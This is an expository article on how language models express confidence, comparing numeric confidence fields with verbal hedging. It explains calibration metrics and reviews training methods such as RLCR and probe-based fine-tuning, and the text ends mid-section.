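# Machine-Readable Confidence Scores and Trained Hedging in Language Model Outputs

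## What are the two ways a model can say how sure it is?

A large language model's wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so people who rely on them want some indication of how far to trust each answer. The model can give this in two ways. It can fill in a confidence field, a designated slot in the output for its own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. It can also hedge, using a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think" in the answer itself to weaken its commitment to a claim. Researchers also call hedges epistemic markers, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines as words or phrases expressing ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness about the content of a text.

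Take an invented example. Someone asks a model who designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol and when it opened. A program that has to file the answer might request JSON, a text format made of named keys and their values, and receive this:

`{"answer": "Isambard Kingdom Brunel, 1864", "confidence": 0.72}`

A person who puts the same question to the same model in a chat window might receive this:

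> Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the bridge, and it probably opened in 1864.

A program can compare a score of 0.72 with a threshold without parsing any English, for instance to send every answer below 0.8 to a human checker. But the score covers the whole answer. If the model is 99% sure of the designer and 73% sure of the date, and the two are independent, the chance that both are right is about 0.72. The chance is about the same if the model is 85% sure of each. The score is therefore the same in both cases, although the checker should look up the date in the first and check everything in the second.

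The sentence hedges the date with "probably" but not the designer, so the reader knows which one to look up. The reader still can't tell how doubtful the date is, because different people read the same hedge differently. This problem is worse for software. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that hedges are not directly comparable from one answer to the next, so a program needs an extra step that maps each phrase to a score.

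Developers can partly work around both limits. They can request a separate confidence for each key, one for the designer and one for the date. They can also have the model fill the field with a phrase instead of a number. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model ten phrases, each with a fixed range. "Likely" covers 0.6 to 0.7, and "Very good chance", where 0.72 would fall, covers 0.7 to 0.8. Because the prompt defines each phrase, a program can read it as easily as a number.

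### Stated confidence, token probability and accuracy

People often run together what a model states, what its token probabilities imply, and how often it is right.

Stated confidence is text. The model produces "0.72" the same way it produces "1864", by generating likely tokens (pieces of text, often words or parts of words). Nothing in that process forces the number to match anything else, so a model could write 0.95 after every answer.

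Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the text it produced. Software reads it from the model's outputs, without the model stating it. An answer usually has several tokens, so their probabilities have to be combined. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is its square root, 0.6.

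An answer's token probability may not be the model's real confidence, so a stated number that differs from it isn't necessarily inaccurate. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that token probabilities represent uncertainty about wording, whereas a person who calls something likely is talking about the claim. For example, "It opened in 1864", "the opening was in 1864" and "1864" all make the same claim but split the available probability between them, so a model could be certain of the date and still give each phrasing a low probability. Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer, including the instructions in the prompt, so the same answer can have several.

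To get around the wording problem, a user can ask the model in a separate query whether its answer is true, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, class this as an implicit measure of confidence, since the model still does not state a figure. Outside users cannot always use this method. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, note that some commercial interfaces return no token probabilities, so their customers have only the text.

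Accuracy is measured over many answers. Whether or not the bridge opened in 1864, that single result can't show that 0.72 was the wrong score to give. Testing the score requires collecting many answers with that score and counting how many were right. All three quantities can differ for the same kind of question. For example, a model's stated confidence might be 0.95, its token probability 0.6, and its accuracy 70%.

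### Factual and faithful calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p.

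This is factual calibration, which compares confidence with the facts. Faithful calibration compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal confidence. Researchers can't measure internal confidence directly, so they usually estimate it from how consistently the model answers when they repeat a question.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, do this claim by claim. They split a response into its separate assertions and sample 20 more responses to the same question. A second model then judges whether each new response supports each assertion, and the share that does so becomes the internal confidence. The second model also rates, from 0 to 1, how decisively the original wording puts each assertion. The faithfulness score is

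1 − the average of |decisiveness − internal confidence| over the assertions.

Suppose all 20 new responses name Brunel, 14 give 1864, and the other six give different years. The internal confidences are then 1.0 for Brunel and 0.7 for the date. If the judge rates the decisiveness of the unhedged statement about Brunel at 1.0 and that of "probably opened in 1864" at 0.7, the sentence scores a perfect 1. Without "probably", the date's decisiveness rises to 1.0. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are then 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15, so the score falls to 0.85.

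A response can do well on one kind of calibration and badly on the other. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20. If it states that answer without hedging, it is perfectly faithful but confidently wrong. A model that is right on 70% of questions about bridges and writes 0.7 after every answer is factually calibrated on bridges. Yet repeated sampling might show that its answers never change on some of those questions and vary widely on others, in which case 0.7 is unfaithful for both groups. Lin and colleagues raise a similar worry about honesty, that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

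Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs factual calibration. Faithfulness matters to anyone who wants the wording to accurately report the model's state, but faithful wording can still express confidence in errors that the model makes consistently.

### Ten answers and three scores

Besides being calibrated, a useful confidence signal should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, though Steyvers and Peters use the psychologists' term, metacognitive sensitivity. An example with ten answers shows how discrimination differs from calibration and what the usual scores measure.

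| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups, or bins, of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each bin. Here each confidence level is a bin that holds half of the answers:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.8 − 0.9| + (5/10) × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

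The model is overconfident at both levels, by 15 percentage points on average. Ten answers are far too few for a real evaluation. With only five answers, the share correct can be 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error here.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

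- Four right answers at 0.9: 4 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.04
- One wrong answer at 0.9: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81
- Two right answers at 0.6: 2 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.32
- Three wrong answers at 0.6: 3 × (0.6 − 0)² = 1.08

The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225. More than a third of the total comes from the single wrong answer at 0.9.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Despite the name, nobody needs to draw a curve to understand it. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs:

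- The right answer has the higher confidence in 4 × 3 = 12 pairs.
- The two tie at 0.9 in 4 × 1 = 4 pairs and at 0.6 in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, which makes 10 ties, worth 5.
- The wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2 × 1 = 2 pairs, worth nothing.

AUROC = (12 + 5) / 24 ≈ 0.71.

Now keep the ten answers fixed and change only the numbers attached to them.

| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
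| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.6 (the original) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.4 brings ECE to zero and leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Giving every answer a score of 0.6 also brings ECE to zero, since six of the ten answers are right, but a constant score is useless for deciding which answers to check. ECE alone cannot distinguish these two cases. The Brier score can, because it depends on discrimination as well as calibration, and it is worse for the constant 0.6 than even for the overconfident original scores.

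The Brier score has another property that matters for training. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the stated confidence q, so the expected score is lowest when q equals p and (q − p)² is zero. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, stating 0.7 would give an expected penalty of 0.42 and stating 1.0 only 0.30, so the model would do best by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, as the constant 0.6 suggests.

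### Prompted or trained, number or words

The simplest way to get a confidence signal from a model is to ask for one in the prompt. A developer can request a probability between 0 and 1, or tell the model to hedge when unsure, and the model complies as well as its general training allows. This is called prompted, or elicited, confidence. The alternative is to change the model so that it reports confidence better, and there are two main ways to do that.

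In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model inputs paired with the outputs they want and adjust its internal parameters to make those outputs more probable. A single question has no correct confidence level to train toward, so Lin and colleagues used the model's success rate on each type of question. If the model gets 40% of a certain kind of multiplication right, they label every example of that kind 40%. They acknowledge that an easy case such as 10 × 10 can get a low label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for the model.

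Reinforcement learning needs no target outputs. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded outputs more probable. For confidence, the reward can be 1 minus the squared difference that the Brier score uses. A right answer at 0.9 then earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 0.5 earns 0.75, and a wrong answer at 0.9 earns 0.19. The procedure only needs to know whether the answer was right, not what the confidence should have been, and over many questions the model earns the most by stating its actual chance of being right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training for calibrated stated confidence as applying a proper scoring rule to a value expressed in language. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*,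 see a further advantage over supervised fine-tuning in that a reward can take account of the order of the numbers, so a near miss can be penalized less than a large error.

Whether to prompt or to train is a separate choice from whether to use numbers or words. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, keep the two apart, calling numbers and words "registers" and treating prompting and fine-tuning as methods of elicitation. All four combinations exist:

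| | Number | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Prompted** | The prompt asks for a confidence key between 0 and 1 | The prompt tells the model to hedge when unsure |
| **Trained** | Training favours numbers that match how often the answers are right | Training favours hedges whose strength matches how likely the claim is to be right |

The usual comparison between a confidence field in JSON and trained hedging is often between opposite corners of this table, a prompted number and trained words. If the hedges were better calibrated, we couldn't tell from the result alone whether the words or the training made the difference. A cleaner test changes one thing at a time. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained one version of a model to give percentages and another version of the same model to use a small set of confidence words, with labels drawn from the same success rates. A single system can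 also make the two choices separately. Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the numbers, then have another model rewrite the response with hedges to match.

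## How is a model trained to report a confidence number?

In an early attempt to train a model to state calibrated confidence, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, using its success rates as the target confidence levels. They then tested it on other kinds of question. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was much worse than people at some sums, so it couldn't do well by copying how sure people usually sound.

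One test set had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these tasks and 21% on the training tasks, so a model that had merely memorized the usual labels would have reported far too little confidence. The trained model was still underconfident, but its Brier score of 0.22 was better than the 0.34 from giving every answer the same confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than this constant-confidence baseline.

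In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that simply asking a model for its confidence could work quite well. They tested models fine-tuned on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Earlier studies had suggested that such fine-tuning makes token probabilities poorly calibrated. On three sets of questions, the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the ECE.

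Halving a large calibration error can still leave a large one. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, for its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.18 on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and 0.66 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which it got only 7% right.

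### Supervised targets

Lin and colleagues gave every problem of a given type the same confidence label. Having the model answer the same question many times gives a target specific to that question. If 13 of 20 answers are right, the target is 65%.

*ConfTuner* (2025) avoids the need for such a target. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to each level it could write. ConfTuner calculates the squared error for each level and weights it by that probability. Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.7 on writing "90%" and 0.3 on writing "50%". The loss is then

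- 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.082 if the answer is right
- 0.7 × (0.9 − 0)² + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0)² = 0.642 if it is wrong.

This loss is a version of the Brier score, and the paper proves that it is a proper scoring rule. Over many answers, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence level closest to its success rate. Training therefore requires only a label for whether each answer was right.

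Xi and colleagues took their targets from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They fitted a linear probe, a formula that converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, to predict whether the coming answer would be right. The probe reads the hidden states after the reasoning and just before the answer. Its ECE was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.075 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.178 and 0.661 for the model's stated confidence. The hidden states therefore held much better information about the model's accuracy than its stated confidence did.

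Outside users can't run a probe, because it needs access to the hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore trained the model to state what the probe would have read:

1. They sampled 20 responses to each of 15,000 trivia questions, with reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence in each.
2. The probe scored every response, and they overwrote the stated confidence with its score.
3. A second model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.
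4. They fine-tuned the base version of the model, which had not yet had any instruction or reasoning training, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe score was 0.665, so the edited response gives a confidence of 66, but it still gives York as the answer because this step doesn't correct answers.

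They also trained versions of Qwen3-14B on the other two kinds of target, using TriviaQA questions each time. The last two columns show averages over three other sets of factual questions.

| Training target | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (prompted confidence) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Measured accuracy on each question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
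| ConfTuner's loss | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe score of each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

All of the training helped. ConfTuner was the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones outside TriviaQA, though this was a single run. It trains only the final number, and when responses also mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases. With the probe targets, this happened in only 0.1% of cases, because the researchers had rewritten both numbers.

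Measured accuracy was the worst of the training targets even though it was the most accurate label. Ten sampled answers gave a closer estimate of the model's true success rate on a question than the probe did. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe score depends only on information in the hidden states, so the trained model can learn to reproduce it for new questions. In their account, measured accuracy also reflects differences between questions that the hidden states don't capture, and the model can only memorize those. Their results fit this explanation, but they say they haven't proved it.

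The probe can miss misconceptions that the model holds consistently. When the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the average probe score was still 0.67. A model trained on probe scores can't be expected to flag misconceptions that the probe misses.

### RLCR: rewarding both the answer and the confidence

Lin and colleagues described reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as more principled than their own method, which they chose partly because it was easier to implement. Reinforcement learning has since become the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches a known right answer and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess scores the same as an answer the model knew, and the model gets no credit for expressing doubt.

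Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added confidence to this reward. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its output in four tagged parts. The "think" part holds its reasoning and the "answer" part its answer. An "analysis" part then discusses how uncertain the answer is, and a "confidence" part gives a number q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

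- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer.

A right answer at 0.9 earns 0.99, while a wrong answer at 0.9 loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 loses only 0.01.

It may seem that the two parts of this reward could conflict. Perfect calibration is easy on an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model might choose bad answers and give them a confidence of zero. The paper's main theorem rules this out as a way to earn more. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as in the earlier derivation for the Brier score. Subtracting this from the expected correctness, p, gives

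expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

Whatever the answer, the model does best by setting its stated confidence q equal to p, the answer's chance of being right. It then earns p² on average, so likelier answers earn more. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, for example, while one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. The best strategy is therefore to give the most likely answer and state its real chance of being right. The theorem shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

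To test this, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They added irrelevant paragraphs and removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the questions, so the model had good reason to be less sure of some answers than others. For comparison with RLCR, they trained the base model the same way on correctness alone, then prompted it for its confidence. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

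| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, prompted | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, prompted | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward and a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only for correctness, and its accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. The gap in ECE overstates RLCR's advantage over other kinds of training, because the correctness-only model was never trained to report confidence. RLCR did only slightly better than a stronger baseline that used a second model to supply the confidence score, but RLCR needs only one model.

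The researchers then repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with an accuracy of 72.7% compared with 72.9% for the correctness reward. This time the second model also reached an ECE of 0.10, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with RLCR's 0.67. A short round of supervised training on written uncertainty analyses raised RLCR's AUROC to the second model's level and lowered its ECE to 0.08. But this training also reduced accuracy on non-mathematical questions from 50.9% to 43.8%.

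Calibration transferred only partly to new kinds of question. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's average ECE on the six other datasets was 0.21, about half that of the base model but seven times its error on HotpotQA. The error also varied widely between datasets. Xi and colleagues quote RLCR's ECE as 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% of questions right. Damani and colleagues found another sign of overconfidence on unfamiliar data when they sampled several answers to the same question. The model's confidences often added up to more than 1, even though only one of the answers could be right.

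RLCR changes the reward and also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested the RLCR model without the analysis and the correctness-only model with it. Without the analysis, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also cut the average output from 249 tokens to 113, which could be worth the higher calibration error for a developer who pays per token.

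### Rewarding Doubt and the logarithmic score

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a different proper scoring rule. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, which is log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This differs from the squared error mainly in how heavily it penalizes wrong answers given with extreme confidence. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, while the squared error never goes above 1. Since log(0) is minus infinity, the researchers kept confidence slightly away from 0 and 1 when they calculated the reward.

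One method trains the confidence separately from the answer. The model first writes an answer, which stays fixed while it gives a whole number from 0 to 10, and only this number affects the reward. The model can't get a higher reward by changing its answer, so the training shouldn't make it less accurate, but it doesn't teach the model to answer better either. RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, which is why its theorem needs a bounded scoring rule. With the logarithmic score instead of the squared error, a deliberately wrong answer could sometimes get a higher reward than an honest attempt.

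Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA. Before training, the confidence it gave when prompted had an ECE of 0.35. They report that training improved calibration substantially and that the improvement carried over to medical and common-sense questions without further training. Their setup is useful for a developer who is happy with a model's answers and wants to change only its confidence scores.

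### From answering thresholds to confidence scores

All of these methods produce a number, but someone else must decide how to use it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examine the decision to answer at all. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they argue that tests which count only right answers encourage guessing, because a guess might score a point and "I don't know" never does.

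Their alternative is to tell the model how sure it must be before answering. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). If the model has a chance p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), which is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives 2 at 0.75, but the formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers or abstains correctly at every threshold, which it can do without ever stating a number.

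They proposed the scheme for tests, but it can also serve as a training reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this at ByteDance with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They put a random threshold in the prompt for each training question and rewarded the model by the rule above. It didn't work. The model refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too much even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

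The model states a confidence with its answer. For a given threshold t, the answer counts if the confidence is at least t, and otherwise the response counts as abstaining. A single response can therefore be scored at every threshold, and the reward is the average of these scores.

This average turns out to be the RLCR reward. Let the stated confidence be c, and give each threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). The answer counts only at thresholds up to c, and at higher ones the response scores 0. A right answer therefore earns

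∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)².

For a wrong answer, the factor 1 − t in the weight cancels the one in the penalty:

−∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c².

These are the two halves of the RLCR reward. At a confidence of 0.9, they again give 0.99 and −0.81.

The weight puts every threshold on the same scale. In the original scheme, a right answer scores 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) more than a wrong one. This difference is 2 at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 at 0.99, so without the weight a few high thresholds would dominate the average. Multiplying by 2(1 − t) makes the difference 2 at every threshold. Wu and colleagues got the same result by rescaling the scores before averaging over all thresholds equally. So RLCR can be seen as training a model for users whose tolerance for error is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

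A developer who knows more about the users could choose other weights. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that any non-negative weighting with finite totals produces a reward under which a model can't gain by misreporting its confidence or by giving a worse answer. The weights can still affect which way an imperfectly trained model errs. In tests on three small models, rewards that punished slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence tended to produce more overconfident models.

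Wu and colleagues trained their model on mathematics with the averaged reward. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems, a smoothed version of ECE fell to 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training on correctness alone. AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. The results were much weaker on SimpleQA, where calibration error fell from 0.82 before training to 0.46, which they describe as on par with leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the 4-billion-parameter model got only 6% of these questions right, so an error of 0.46 means it was still far too confident.

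Another version of the method avoids having one score cover a whole answer. The model splits its solution into steps and gives each a confidence score. The training data shows only whether the final answer was right, so the step scores have to be combined into one. Multiplying them works poorly for judging individual steps. Ten steps at 0.8 multiply to about 0.11, a sensible score for a wrong solution, even though no single step looks doubtful. If the lowest score is used instead, the model can reach 0.11 only by giving at least one step a score that low. With this rule, the AUROC for individual steps was 0.79, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 before training.

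Putting a threshold in the prompt may still work, despite the failed experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, which trains a model to answer or abstain according to the threshold in its prompt. This suits applications where the user can set a threshold in advance. A stated confidence number is more flexible because software can apply a new threshold later without running the model again.

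### Repeating the results on other models

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with RLCR and with their own modified reward. Their tests included difficult competition problems, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Damani and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE on mathematics.

| Model | Correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
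| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.22 | 56.5%, 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, 0.32 | 66.0%, 0.16 | 66.1%, 0.15 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5%, 0.35 | 52.1%, 0.29 | 56.7%, 0.25 |

RLCR improved calibration in all three models. According to RLCR's theorem, calibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but in practice RLCR's accuracy was two points lower than the correctness reward's on Qwen2.5-7B and more than seven points lower on the Llama model.

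RL-ARC asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls as the two confidences move apart. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as confidence in the reasoning rises. With these penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule for the answer's confidence. For example, if both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most by stating 0.4 as its confidence in the answer. Lowering stated confidence this way may be useful if training would otherwise leave the model overconfident. Lee and Lee's tests on non-mathematical questions fit this explanation. With Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty for wrong answers alone lowered ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty for right answers raised accuracy but made almost no difference to calibration.

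Xi and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. Before settling on their probe method, they tried several training runs on Qwen3-14B with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, of 437 steps, the model's average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Fine-tuning the same starting model on probe scores gave an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA.

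They tuned these runs only lightly and conclude only that calibration didn't emerge easily in their setting. One possible reason is the training algorithm, which samples several responses to a question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If almost all of the responses give a confidence near 0.92, their confidence numbers create little difference in reward, so training does little to lower them. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it can train the model on a low confidence, such as 30%, that the model would never have written itself. The starting point might also matter. Damani and colleagues began with a base model, while Xi and colleagues began with one that already routinely stated high confidence.

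All of these reinforcement-learning experiments on stated confidence used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works on the largest models. Wu and colleagues prompted several leading models from 2025 for their confidence on BeyondAIME, without training them. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.45 for Qwen3-Max. Part of the difference is because GPT-5 was right more often, 68% of the time compared with about 54% for the other two. Its confidence scores were hardly better than Gemini's at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.70. The 4-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues had trained for the task had an AUROC of 0.90.

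## How is a model trained to hedge in words?

A model can learn to hedge from example answers or from rewards, just as it can learn to report a number. Scoring the hedges is harder. Researchers can compare a stated confidence of 0.7 directly with the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. To do the same for "probably", they first have to decide what probability the word stands for, or find out how readers interpret it.

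### Why models rarely hedge by default

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe asking nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions in 2023. With an ordinary prompt, no more than 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for one, about 65% did, but the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers worded as certain were right only 53% of the time, though they were still more accurate than answers worded as doubtful, which were right 32% of the time. Guessing would score 25%.

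They traced the problem to training on human preferences. In this training, people pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the versions trained on preferences did the opposite. One publicly available reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

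The human raters' bias against hedging was much weaker than these scores suggest. In the datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected responses and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common among the rejected responses, so the raters didn't simply favour certainty. The hedged responses may also have been worse in other ways. Still, a small bias in the data can matter if the reward model exaggerates it. Tests that reward guessing also discourage hedging.

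Later studies also found that models seldom hedge. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) reports that five Gemini and GPT models never hedged when given a standard prompt, even though their answers to some questions changed from one sample to the next.

By 2025, some models could hedge usefully when told to. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) scored how confident the wording of answers to SimpleQA sounded. By default, Claude Sonnet 4's wording had an AUROC of 0.62. An instruction to hedge when unsure raised this to 0.82 and cut its ECE from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5's default AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, and the same instruction raised it only to 0.53. The AUROC figures count a refusal as zero confidence, so some of Claude's improvement may come from declining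 to answer. In a separate test, GPT-5 hedged better when it could reason at length first.

The companies' published policies set a higher standard than this. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a May 2024 document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's ranking depends on whether the answer is right, as factual calibration does, while Anthropic's wording is closer to faithful calibration.

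### Turning a predicted chance into words

An early method left the decision about how sure to sound to a separate predictor. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. It got only 4.8% of trivia questions right but answered 29% of them confidently. They added three steps:

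1. A small network, the calibrator, reads BlenderBot's hidden states for the question and answer, and predicts the chance that the answer is right. They trained it on 50,000 trivia questions, using software to check each answer against a list of accepted ones.
2. A threshold turns this chance into an instruction to sound confident (above 0.375) or unsure (below it).
3. A version of BlenderBot fine-tuned to follow such instructions rewrites the answer, keeping its content as far as possible.

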